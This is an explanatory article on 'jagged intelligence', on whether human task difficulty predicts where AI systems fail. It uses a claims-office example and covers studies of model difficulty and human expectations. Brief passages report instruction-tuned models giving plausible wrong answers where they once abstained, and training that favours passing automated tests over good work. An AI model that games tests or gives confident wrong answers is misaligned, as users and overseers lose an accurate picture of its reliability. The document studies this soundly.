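# Can human experts tell which tasks an AI will find hard?

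## What it means to know an AI's strengths and weaknesses

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do some things well that most people find hard and fail at others that most people find easy. Researchers and journalists call this "jagged intelligence". It matters to anyone who gives work to such a system, because people tend to guess what a machine can do from how hard the work would be for a person. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out in *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that a person's skill at one kind of problem can often predict their skill at similar ones, but that this does not hold for current AI systems.

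An insurer's claims office might use an AI system to read the 1,000 letters it receives each month and propose a decision on each one: pay, pay in part, refuse, or ask for more documents. A member of staff checks each proposal before the reply goes out. The manager can also have her staff decide some letters without the system. To choose those letters well, she has to know which ones the system is likely to get wrong, how many of the wrong proposals her staff would notice, and how much damage the unnoticed ones would do.

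### Why an average score is not enough

Two vendors each offer the office a system that proposes the right decision for 96% of the 1,000 letters it receives each month, so the manager can expect 40 wrong proposals a month from either one. The first system errs on 4% of letters of every type. The second makes all its mistakes on claims for water damage that two policies both cover, and gets 40 of the 50 letters of that type wrong. If the manager knows this, she can have her staff handle those 50 letters and avoid all the second system's errors. If she knows only the 96% figure, she gets 40 errors whichever system she buys, and with the second, four in five claimants with overlapping policies get a wrong proposal.

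A system's competence profile is how likely it is to succeed on each kind of task. Its average score depends on both that profile and the mix of work. After a winter of burst pipes, 200 of the 1,000 letters might concern overlapping water-damage policies. The lopsided system would then get 160 letters wrong, and its accuracy would drop to 84% even though the system hadn't changed, while the even system would stay at 96%.

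Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) make the same point with real scores in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They subtract the human average from a model's score on a task, then divide by the human standard deviation. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the average of human experts on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below the human average on a set of visual puzzles. The mean of the two, 0.49, suggests a system slightly better than people, which does not describe its performance on either task. They also compute a "jaggedness index", the spread of these standardised scores. It was 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which beat the human average on both tasks. Two tasks are very few for a profile, and Morris and colleagues offer the figures only to illustrate the method. Because the index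 is a single number, a manager could learn from it that a system's performance is uneven, but not that it does badly on water damage.

Their definition measures jaggedness relative to people, so a system that is equally worse than people at everything has an index of zero. Such a system might be weak, but people could predict its failures from their own.

The economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, gives a further reason to distrust averages. He compares an AI to a bridge whose pylons are the things it has learned. If the spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the way on the long spans, so the average span under their feet is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a task picked at random is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one, which statisticians call the inspection paradox.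 Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer ones. The model is deliberately simple, with all tasks laid out along a line, but it explains how a system can improve steadily and still surprise its users. How far any actual test suite understates the errors that users meet is an empirical matter.

### Two kinds of difficulty, two kinds of knowledge

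Human difficulty is how likely people are to fail a task. One can measure it by counting failures or estimate it by asking people what they expect, and the results can differ. Ege Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, suggests that people call a task hard when the best performers do much better than the typical one. Nearly everyone can recognise a face, so recognising faces seems easy, however much work the brain puts into it. In the claims office, working out a partial payment seems hard because good clerks do it better than weak ones, while noticing that the letter comes from the policyholder's widow seems to take no work because nearly every clerk can do it.

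Model difficulty is how likely a given AI system is to fail a task. To show how this differs from difficulty for humans, Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not outline every cat in a photograph as well as a person does until the 2010s. More recent examples show the contrast within a single type of system. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, recalls that in the summer of 2025 AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, a software engineer in Sri Lanka told several leading chatbots that he had to take his car to a repair shop 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. They told him to walk. Metz adds that many of the weaknesses people noticed in 2024 and early 2025 have since disappeared, so model difficulty is specific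 to a system and a date.

The people in the office can also have two different kinds of knowledge, domain expertise and model familiarity. Domain expertise is the ability to do a kind of work and judge whether it was done well. Model familiarity is knowledge of how a particular AI system behaves, gained by using or testing it. An adjuster with twenty years of experience in water damage has domain expertise but no familiarity with the system on the day it arrives. A technician who has run thousands of old letters through the system may know that it makes mistakes whenever a file contains two policy numbers, yet be unable to decide a claim.

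Familiarity with an AI takes time to acquire and goes out of date. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, quoted by Willison (2024), wrote that knowing what models can and cannot do requires a lot of experience with them. He advised organisations to keep a list of tasks that AI cannot quite do yet and retry them whenever a model changes. Katherine Kellogg, a management professor at MIT, recommended in MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity* that firms give employees an onboarding phase, with feedback, to learn where the AI works well and where it doesn't. Both recommendations imply that knowing the work is not enough to know what an AI can do.

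### What a good prediction looks like

Suppose the office sets aside 100 appeals, and the system gets 80 of them right. A team leader gives the system an 80% chance of getting each one right. She is perfectly calibrated, because her stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. But her forecasts don't help the manager decide which appeals to hold back.

Her colleague says 60% for each of the 80 letters the system gets right and 40% for each of the 20 it gets wrong. His percentages are badly off, since the actual success rates for the two groups are 100% and 0%. Yet if the manager holds back every letter the colleague rated below 50%, all the remaining letters are correct. The colleague has good discrimination, which is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail.

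Choosing between letters takes discrimination. Calibration counts when the manager has to compare a forecast with a fixed standard. If a proposal is worth having only at 75% or better, the colleague's figures would lead her to keep all 100 appeals from the system, including the 80 it would have got right. (Gans uses the word differently. His "calibrated user" can see how reliable the system is at the task in hand, which is closer to discrimination. Such a user can profit even from a system too unreliable to use on everything, by crossing the short spans and staying off the long ones.)

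### Automation risk, and the two chances to reduce it

How much any of this matters depends on the harm. Automation risk is the expected harm from handing a task to an AI:

automation risk = error rate × share of errors that go unnoticed × cost of an unnoticed error

Suppose the staff notice 30 of the 40 wrong proposals in a month. Their detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that they catch, is 75%, and the other quarter of the errors go out to claimants. If those errors cost $500 each on average, the risk per letter is 0.04 × 0.25 × $500, or $5, which comes to $5,000 a month. The $500 has to be the average cost of the errors the staff miss. An office that catches every misspelt name but misses the wrongly refused disability claims would get far too low a figure if it averaged over all its errors.

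Gans combines the harm from an error and the ease of checking into one "stakes" parameter. Separating them is more useful for the office, because a manager can train better checkers but can do much less about the harm a wrongly refused claim does to the person who made it.

People can reduce the risk at two points. Before handing a letter over, they can predict whether the system will get it right and hold it back if they doubt it, which lowers the error rate among the letters the system handles. Afterwards they can check the proposal, which lowers the share of errors that go unnoticed. Predicting draws on knowledge of the system's competence profile, while checking takes the domain expertise to recognise a wrong decision. An adjuster who would never have guessed that the system handles overlapping policies badly may still spot the bad proposal immediately. Prediction also makes checking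 faster, since staff who know which 50 letters are risky can read those closely and skim the others.

The balance between the two may be shifting. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, review experiments on people working with AI and conclude that people should shift towards specifying tasks, verifying results and oversight. They also note that this shift hardly shows yet in labour market data. Where it happens, the office relies more on checking for its protection.

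### From Moravec's paradox to "jagged"

The idea that machines and people find different things hard is older than language models. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but that building one that could see and move about as well as a one-year-old would be hard or even impossible. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The use of "jagged" to describe AI's abilities dates from September 2023, when Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues released *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a working paper that the journal *Organization Science* published in March 2026. By a "jagged technological frontier" they meant that two tasks which look equally hard to a professional can fall on opposite sides of the line between work where AI helps and work where it does harm. The management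 consultants in their experiment could not readily see that line even in their own field. According to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), professionals get no obvious signal of which side a task is on. On 25 July 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, posted the term "jagged intelligence", which he said he had come up with, and gave the example of a model wrongly answering whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. O'Toole (2026) recounts in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, that Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, replied three minutes later with a link to it, and that Karpathy conceded he might have come across it before.

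Moravec's paradox is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan (2026) argues that nobody has tested it and that it seems plausible because of a biased choice of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as playing tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting, so the tasks that remain are easy for people and hard for computers, or the reverse. Erdil accepts more of the paradox. He thinks difficulty for humans correlates at best weakly with difficulty for AI, but he too rejects the view that the two are unrelated.

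If the system reliably failed on the letters clerks find easy and handled the ones they find hard, the manager of the claims office could give it the hard letters and leave the easy ones to the clerks. A loose relation between what clerks find hard and where the system fails is much worse for her, because neither the rule "it can do what we find easy" nor its opposite picks out the right letters.

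### The argument in seven steps

The worry about delegating work to AI combines claims that people often make separately. Set out in order, with the last as the conclusion, they are:

1. People hand a task to an AI when they expect it to succeed.
2. They form that expectation largely from human difficulty, their sense of how hard the task is for a person.
3. An AI's errors do not follow human difficulty closely enough for such expectations to be reliable.
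4. Domain expertise does not close the gap. Someone who knows the work well still cannot say which tasks the AI will get wrong.
5. Checking the AI's output needs domain expertise.
6. Using the AI erodes that expertise, because experienced staff stop practising and newcomers never learn to do the work unaided.
7. So nobody can read the automation risk off the record, since the record contains only the errors that somebody noticed.

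Some of these steps matter more than others. An office whose staff predicted badly could still measure its risk if its checkers caught nearly every error. It could also limit the damage from checkers losing their skill if it knew which letters to hold back. The serious case is when both protections fail together, and that depends heavily on the claim that using AI erodes expertise. The evidence for this claim is divided. Margondai and colleagues find early field results consistent with a loss of unaided skill, but the largest meta-analysis, which covers earlier technologies, points the other way.

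## How far tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI

The third step of the argument is that a task's difficulty for people does not predict an AI's errors well enough to guide the AI's users. To test this, researchers need to measure how hard the same tasks are for people and for the AI.

### Measuring difficulty

The simplest measure of how hard a task is for people is the share who fail it. For example, the New York Times shows how many of 10,000 solvers found each word in Spelling Bee, a daily puzzle in which players make words from seven letters. Few kinds of work have counts like these, so researchers often use proxies, such as a question's grade level, the number of steps in its solution or an expert's rating.

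For an AI, the matching measure is the success rate over repeated attempts, because the same system can get a question right once and wrong the next time. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has a suite of about 230 tasks. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), each model typically attempts each task eight times. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate on any one task. A system with a true success rate of 70% would succeed on all eight in about one of every 17 sets of eight attempts.

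Success rates also depend on who takes the test. A question that 40% of weak systems answer correctly may be easier than one that 50% of strong systems answer correctly. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, handles this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, apply its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model, to language models:

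P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The probability that a system succeeds at a task is 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − b))), where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the system has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% when ability is one unit higher than difficulty, and to 97% when it is about 3.5 units higher.

The model gives each task a single difficulty, so it ranks the tasks in the same order for every system. A system that fails only on overlapping water-damage policies does not fit that assumption. A difficulty estimated from thousands of systems therefore describes how hard a task is for AI in general, which may differ from how hard it is for the one system a claims office has bought.

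Another approach uses the time people need. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on the tasks they gave to the models. A model's "50% time horizon" is the human completion time at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's formula, with s for steepness, has the same shape as the Rasch model:

P(success) = σ( s × (log h − log t) )

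Here σ is the same S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + e^−x). The logarithm of t, the time a person needs, replaces difficulty, and the logarithm of h, the model's time horizon, replaces ability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR fits a separate curve for each model. The steepness s determines how well human time predicts success. If s is large, the chance of success drops quickly once tasks take longer than the horizon. If s is near zero, knowing how long a letter takes a clerk barely helps predict whether the model will get it right.

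### The *Nature* study of 32 models

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) used the same sets of questions to study what people expect to be hard, where AI systems fail and whether people notice the failures. The study tested ten models from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from BigScience's BLOOM family. The newest were two versions of GPT-4 from 2023, so the error rates are out of date.

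The five sets of questions were:

- additions, with numbers of up to 100 digits
- anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- geography questions, such as which is the largest city within 98 km of Altea
- multiple-choice science questions, from basic facts to graduate level
- "transforms", which are small office tasks such as extracting the domain from an email address or moving the items on an agenda.

Zhou and colleagues asked the models every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers. A program scored each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. An answer was avoidant if the model declined, evaded the question or produced text that did not answer it.

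In the first of two human studies, S1, participants attempted questions and reported how hard they found them. Zhou and colleagues then looked for a feature of each question that matched people's expectations of difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum, the number of letters in an anagram or the obscurity of a city. They converted these features to a scale from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people who would be expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, "ngiotuq" (quoting) scores 50, and a 16-letter jumble of "acknowledgements" scores 97. Because the scale is based on people's own estimates, it reflects the kind of difficulty a manager has in mind when deciding what to delegate.

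The harder people judged a question to be, the less often the models answered it correctly. The correlations were high for every model family and question set except BLOOM on addition.

But the models also failed on very easy questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of the easiest questions right, after correcting for guessing in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor, GPT-3.5-turbo, mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. The only questions on which any model came close to being safe to rely on were science questions up to medium difficulty, which GPT-4 answered almost perfectly.

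These two findings are compatible because a correlation requires only a trend. Suppose a system gets 90% of easy questions right, 70% of middling ones and 50% of hard ones. Its success falls as difficulty rises, but it still gets one easy question in ten wrong. Zhou and colleagues measure difficulty concordance more strictly, by how closely a model comes to getting everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong beyond it. Models trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers than the raw versions, but their correct answers were less concordant with human difficulty.

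Instruction training also changed how the models failed. Raw models often produced something that was plainly not an answer, so users could at least see the failure. The trained models replaced many of these non-answers with plausible wrong answers, and avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4. Avoidance also rose little with difficulty, so the models rarely avoided the questions they were most likely to get wrong. Wording generally affected the trained models less. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that fails when asked to "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =". Some wordings that helped with hard questions led to more errors on easy ones, so a user who chose a wording by testing it on hard questions could get worse results on easy ones.

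The second human study, S2, tested whether people can make up for a model's errors by checking its output. Participants marked each output correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. If they caught nearly all the errors on easy questions, those questions would still be safe to delegate. They did so only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check the answer by adding the numbers or comparing the letters. On other tasks, they often marked wrong answers correct. They recognised when questions were hard but did not reject more answers as a result.

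Zhou and colleagues list several limits. The participants in both human studies were mostly non-experts, and an experienced adjuster might find different questions hard and catch errors that a member of the public misses. The researchers did not know how often real users choose each wording. They also left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Today's leading models reason at length before they answer, so the finding that no level of difficulty is free of errors could differ for them. None of the newer studies discussed below repeats the whole design, with the same question sets and people checking the answers.

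### What newer models get wrong

Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, used the word game Spelling Bee because it has data on how often people fail to find each word. They gave 58 puzzles from June and July 2025 to Qwen3 models of several sizes, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, in 39 configurations that varied the model and the amount of reasoning allowed. Words that fewer people found also tended to be harder for the models, but the relation was loose. The rank correlation between human and model difficulty ranged from 0.28 to 0.42, where 1 means the two orders match and 0 means they are unrelated.

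The exceptions included words that most people found and the models almost always missed. About 83% of people found "loll" and 84% found "illicit", but the models missed each of them 98% of the time. "Data" was similar, with 91% of people finding it and the models missing it 94% of the time. Weak models may partly explain these rates, since 30 of the 39 configurations were Qwen3 models, the best of which found only 23% of the words. But Claude Haiku and GPT-5-mini also missed "loll" in at least 25 of their 27 attempts. The word appeared in three puzzles, which makes 117 attempts across all configurations, and a miss rate of 98.3% means that only two succeeded. The human figures may be somewhat high, because the newspaper offers players hints. None of the models was among the strongest of its time, and leaving a word out of a long list is a milder failure than giving a wrong answer.

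In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) tested a much stronger model on puzzles they wrote, in which three clues point to different senses of one Dutch word. For example, a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession lead to *advocaat*. Three native speakers attempted each of 200 puzzles. The table shows how often several OpenAI models solved the puzzles, grouped by how many of the three people solved them.

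| Model | No person solved it (43 puzzles) | One did (47) | Two did (53) | All three did (57) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 31.8% | 45.4% | 62.6% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 46.5% | 63.5% | 75.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |

Every model here still failed more often on the groups of puzzles that people found harder. But GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, solved 72.5% of the puzzles that defeated all three people, so someone who withheld those puzzles because they looked too hard would have missed many correct solutions. On the easiest puzzles, the failure rate fell from 21.9% with GPT-4o to 4.7% with Sol, a larger proportional drop than on the hardest. Zhou and colleagues, by contrast, found that performance on easy questions hardly improved in the step to GPT-4.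 Sol's 4.7% is fewer than three puzzles out of 57, so the test is too small to show whether a stronger model would bring it to zero.

The relation looks weaker still when researchers use proxies for human difficulty. Kordi and colleagues estimated how hard each question in six sets of test questions was for AI by applying the Rasch formula to the results of more than 4,000 models on each set. They compared these estimates with school grade, length, the number of reasoning steps and, for one set, expert ratings. Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of steps correlated with difficulty for the models at 0.49 in a set of school maths problems and at −0.08 in a set of competition problems. Newer models from outside the sample also did worse on the questions with higher difficulty estimates.

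Length and school grade may be poor measures of what people find hard, but mathematics also offers evidence from difficulty scores that match human performance. Helzerman, Wilson and McLeman (2026), in *How Hard is Math?*, collected problems and results from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. People's difficulty scores for the problems correlated strongly with contestants' results but aligned poorly with measures taken from language models' solutions. *RIDE* (2025) similarly reports that the accuracy of 35 models on 2,000 maths questions departed from human difficulty levels.

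The objection still matters, because the choice of proxy makes a large difference. *Four Quadrants of Difficulty* (Toborek, Müller and Bauckhage, 2026) studied a task in which annotators judge how one sentence relates to another. Sentence length, rare words and other general features of the text were almost useless for predicting which examples three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2) had trouble learning. The models did tend to have more trouble with examples on which the human annotators disagreed. If the same holds for claims letters, the manager would learn more by asking whether two clerks would decide a letter differently than by looking at how long or technical it is.

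### Completion time as a guide

One advantage of human completion time is that people can estimate it for almost any task. It predicts AI success well on METR's tasks, which are mostly software and research engineering. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They drew 6,648 tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs, and had 41 language models carry out examples of them. Workers with experience of the job estimated how long each task would take and rated the output on a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits.

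Mertens and colleagues found that AI did only slightly worse on tasks that take people longer. When the time a person needs rises tenfold, the log-odds of success fall by 0.27, which would lower a 60% success rate to about 53%. In METR's data, the log-odds fall by 1.08, which would lower the same rate to about 34%. For office and administrative support, Mertens and colleagues estimate a drop of only 0.14. In 11 of the 22 occupation groups, including law, they could not distinguish the drop from zero.

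They considered several reasons why their curve is so much flatter than METR's. METR's suite includes tasks that take seconds, but the slope in its data was still −0.99 without the shortest ones. The workers may have misjudged the times, but the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap. Pooling many different models did not explain it either, because the curves for single models were also flat. They consider the kind of work a more important explanation, because much office work lacks the definite right answer that there is in finding a bug or implementing a known algorithm. They also kept only tasks where GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save at least 10% of the time, which may have flattened the curve by removing long tasks that the models would have failed.

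When success follows an S-shaped curve, Zhou and colleagues' measure of difficulty concordance is the curve's greatest steepness. If the curve is steep, a manager could find a task length below which the system nearly always succeeds and give it only tasks shorter than that. Mertens and colleagues found a flat curve, which offers no such cut-off. They estimate that the best models in mid-2024 had a success rate of 67% on tasks that take people about six minutes and 44% on tasks that take about five days. Even by the third quarter of 2025, the best models reached 80% only on tasks that took people about five minutes or less. Newer models did better by a similar amount at every task length, so the curve rose without becoming steeper.

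### How quickly a gap can close

Some tests consist of tasks on which people and AI differ as much as possible. The ARC-AGI series, from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, uses puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI. Such a test can show how long the difference lasts, but not how common these tasks are in ordinary work, because the designers chose the tasks for that difference. Narayanan made the same argument against Moravec's paradox.

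The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and places the test-taker in a series of interactive environments. People can solve all of them. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). On 24 July Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%, as the foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5*. On 3 September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% using the foundation's Standard harness, the software that presents the task to a model and carries out its moves.

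Astra also scored 99.9% that day on the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its working memory. The foundation treats the 62.7% as the like-for-like figure in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The gap between the two scores shows that how hard a task is for AI depends on the surrounding software as well as on the model. It does not show progress over time, since both tests took place on the same day. A vendor could change which letters a system gets wrong by updating the software, without changing the model's name.

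### When "easy" is not safe enough

Even when the tasks people find hard are also the ones an AI gets wrong most often, the AI may still make too many errors on the easy ones. Suppose the claims office sorts 3,000 letters into three equal groups by how hard its clerks find them. The system gets 97% of the easy letters right, 85% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones, so it makes 30, 150 and 400 errors. If the manager gives the system only the easy letters, she avoids 550 of the 580 errors. But if she can tolerate only 5 errors per 1,000 letters, 30 is still six times her limit.

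Choosing the letters more strictly may not help. If the errors are spread evenly among the easy letters, the easiest 200 will still produce 6 errors, when she can accept only 1. Her staff could make up the difference by checking the letters, but they would have to catch 25 of the 30 errors. At the 75% detection rate from the earlier example, seven or eight wrong decisions would still reach claimants.

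Performance at this level is hard to measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a time horizon accurately at 99% success would take many more tasks, and very short ones. The results would also depend more on choices of method and on faulty tasks. A few faulty tasks could account for most of the apparent failures at 99% success, though they hardly matter at 50%. The published curves are therefore least informative at the success rates an office like this one needs.

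If the 30 failures share a feature other than difficulty, such as two policy numbers in one file, the manager could hold back the letters that have it. That requires some idea of what makes a task hard for an AI and easy for a person.

### Why the two kinds of difficulty diverge

One proposed cause is how often something appears in the text a model learned from. In the Dutch puzzles, words that appear more often in a large collection of news were easier for both models (a correlation of 0.45) and people (0.34). Frequency therefore explains some of the agreement between human and model difficulty, and it can make the two differ only where written text differs from people's experience. Word frequency also can't explain why models miss "data", which is very common in their training text.

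Tuck and Verma suggest that the rarity of letter patterns matters more. A language model generates text by choosing likely continuations, and in a normal sentence the context makes "data" likely. Spelling Bee has no such context, so a pattern such as d-a-t-a or a doubled consonant may be too unlikely to appear in the model's list. This would fit the cluster of misses that includes "papa", "nana" and "annotation". They present this as a hypothesis that their experiment suggested but did not test.

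Another possible explanation is the way text is split into tokens. Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into these chunks, which are often several letters long, so "illicit" may reach the model as one or two tokens with no separate sign of the double l. Tuck and Verma checked part of this idea with the Qwen3 models, which all split text the same way. Once they accounted for a word's length in letters, the number of tokens did not help predict which words the models missed (a partial correlation of −0.004). None of the 39 configurations listed a word with a forbidden letter in its final answer, which would be surprising if the models had no access to spelling. This is decent evidence that tokens are not why long words are harder, but it is weaker evidence about doubled letters in short words, and it covers only one family of models.

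Another proposed explanation is that models are trained on answers a program can check. Developers can reward a model automatically when its proof is valid or its code passes a test, but they have no such signal for a tactful condolence letter. Models should then become strong at tasks that can be checked this way, however hard those tasks are for people. METR found that AI agents score substantially lower when it judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, as one would expect if training had favoured passing the tests. The labour-market results fit this explanation less well. Mertens and colleagues found a success rate of 55.6% for computer and mathematical tasks, where checks are common, and 63.9% for office and administrative support. The computer and mathematical tasks took people 20 hours on average and the office tasks about three, but success rates in the study fell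 so slowly with task length that this difference explains only part of the gap.

Zhou and colleagues suspect that developers' choices more generally contribute to these errors. Training data has come to include more difficult material, which may crowd out simple examples, and developers want high benchmark scores, which a model can reach without getting every easy question right. Training with human feedback has also tended to penalise hedging, which would explain why models began giving plausible wrong answers to questions they would previously have avoided.

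Most of this evidence is indirect because it compares finished models without varying their training. Kordi and colleagues instead divided each set of questions into ten levels of difficulty for AI, trained seven small and medium-sized models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other levels. The models improved most at levels next to the one they had trained on and less at more distant levels, and some got worse at levels far from their training. Practice on hard questions therefore did not reliably improve performance on easy ones, which is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' explanation. But these models had at most 14 billion parameters, and the experiment covered only a short round of training after the developers' own.

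## How people form expectations about an AI

The mismatch between which tasks are hard for people and which are hard for an AI does harm only if people use the first to predict the second. According to the first two steps of the argument, people give an AI a task when they expect it to succeed, and they judge that largely by how hard the task is for a person. Two groups of economists and computer scientists have studied this habit and described it differently.

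### Two accounts of one habit

If a manager at a claims office sees a new AI system correctly calculate a difficult partial payment, she may conclude that it can also handle a change of address, because any clerk who can calculate the payment can also change an address. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection, the assumption that whatever predicts success for a person also predicts success for an AI.

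Their account has two parts, and the first is a reasonable way to judge people. As in the Rasch formula, each person has one level of ability and each task one level of difficulty, so unexpected results are the most informative. Suppose half of an agency's clerks are strong and half are weak. The strong ones get 99% of easy letters and 60% of hard letters right, and the weak ones get 90% and 10%. If a new clerk gets a hard letter right, the chance that she is strong rises from 50% to 86%, while getting an easy letter right raises it only to 52%. Failing on an easy letter lowers the chance from 50% to 9%, and failing on a hard one lowers it only to 31%.

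The second part is the projection itself:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × model difficulty

Here λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. If a task has a human difficulty of 60 and a model difficulty of 20, someone with a λ of 0.5 expects it to have a difficulty of 40 for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux derive this formula by assuming that people start from human difficulty and adjust it based on what they know about the AI. λ is larger when that knowledge is less reliable, so people who know little about the AI should rely most on human difficulty.

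In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study what people infer about a model from an answer they have seen it give. Their "human generalization function", b(x | x′, f), is the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

Human projection is a hypothesis about why people expect what they do before they have seen the AI do anything. Expectations formed this way are wrong wherever human and model difficulty differ. The generalization function describes how beliefs change, whatever the reason, and those changes could be accurate. If the manager saw the system fail on a file with two policy numbers and began to doubt it on other such files, she would be generalising well, without considering how hard the files are for people.

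### What people expected of ChatGPT on school maths

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people did not predict an AI's success. They used 414 multiple-choice problems from TIMSS, an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. Adults recruited online answered 67% correctly on average. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% correctly, and it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty. The share of people who failed a problem explained only 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's success.

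In the main experiment, 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had answered each of ten problems correctly, and another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants tried each problem themselves first and could earn a small bonus for accurate estimates. On average they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was almost exactly right. But they misjudged its competence profile, expecting it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and about 65% of the hardest, when the true figure was close to 80% for both. A manager with similar beliefs would gain nothing by holding back the hardest letters, because the system would make errors just as often on the ones she let through.

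When the share of people who failed a problem rose by ten percentage points, participants lowered their estimate for ChatGPT by about three points, half as much as for a person. They may still have assumed that ChatGPT finds the same problems hard as people do, but pictured it as a very good student, who would fail fewer of them. That would fit the estimates for a human test-taker, which the most optimistic tenth of participants lowered at nearly the same rate as those judging ChatGPT.

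A problem's difficulty for humans explained about 12% of the variation in beliefs about ChatGPT, compared with 39% for beliefs about people. Much of the rest came from differences between participants, some of whom expected more of ChatGPT on every problem. The argument's second step, that people form their expectations "largely" from human difficulty, is therefore too strong. Human difficulty clearly shifted expectations in the wrong direction, but participants' general opinions of AI also affected them.

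Dreyfuss and Raux then asked each participant to estimate ChatGPT's chances of solving a hard problem, showed them whether it had solved a different problem, and asked them to estimate its chances on the first one again. Participants gained more confidence when ChatGPT solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one, and lost more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one. If people's failure rates on two problems differed by 80 percentage points, the estimates imply that the effect of seeing ChatGPT succeed would differ by about 13 percentage points between them, and the effect of seeing it fail by about 6. Such reactions make sense when judging a person, but they were mistaken on these problems because failing an easy one revealed no more about ChatGPT than failing a hard one.

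### From wrong beliefs to wrong decisions

Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically why people may not correct such beliefs even after using an AI system for a while. Suppose clerks get 78% of easy letters and 23% of hard letters right, and the AI gets 66% of both. Their manager should give the AI only the hard letters. When she does, she sees it beat her clerks by a wide margin. If she projects fully (λ = 1), she concludes that it is more able than they are and so must be better at easy letters too, and she hands those over as well. Someone who projects fully can settle on using the AI for everything or for nothing, but never for only one kind of task. Using it for nothing is always stable, because a manager who never uses the AI sees no evidence that would change her mind.

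The figures in this example come from an experiment in which participants made 60 such choices. For each maths problem, they chose either a person or the AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Then they decided who should handle ten more problems of each type. One group used "Morgan", an AI with a name and a human-like logo whose example answers appeared as if someone were typing them. The other group used a "black box", which the instructions described without human terms. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the black box to weaken projection.

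| Final choice | "Morgan" (59 people) | Black box (58 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI for both types of problem | 34% | 15% |
| AI for hard problems only (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |

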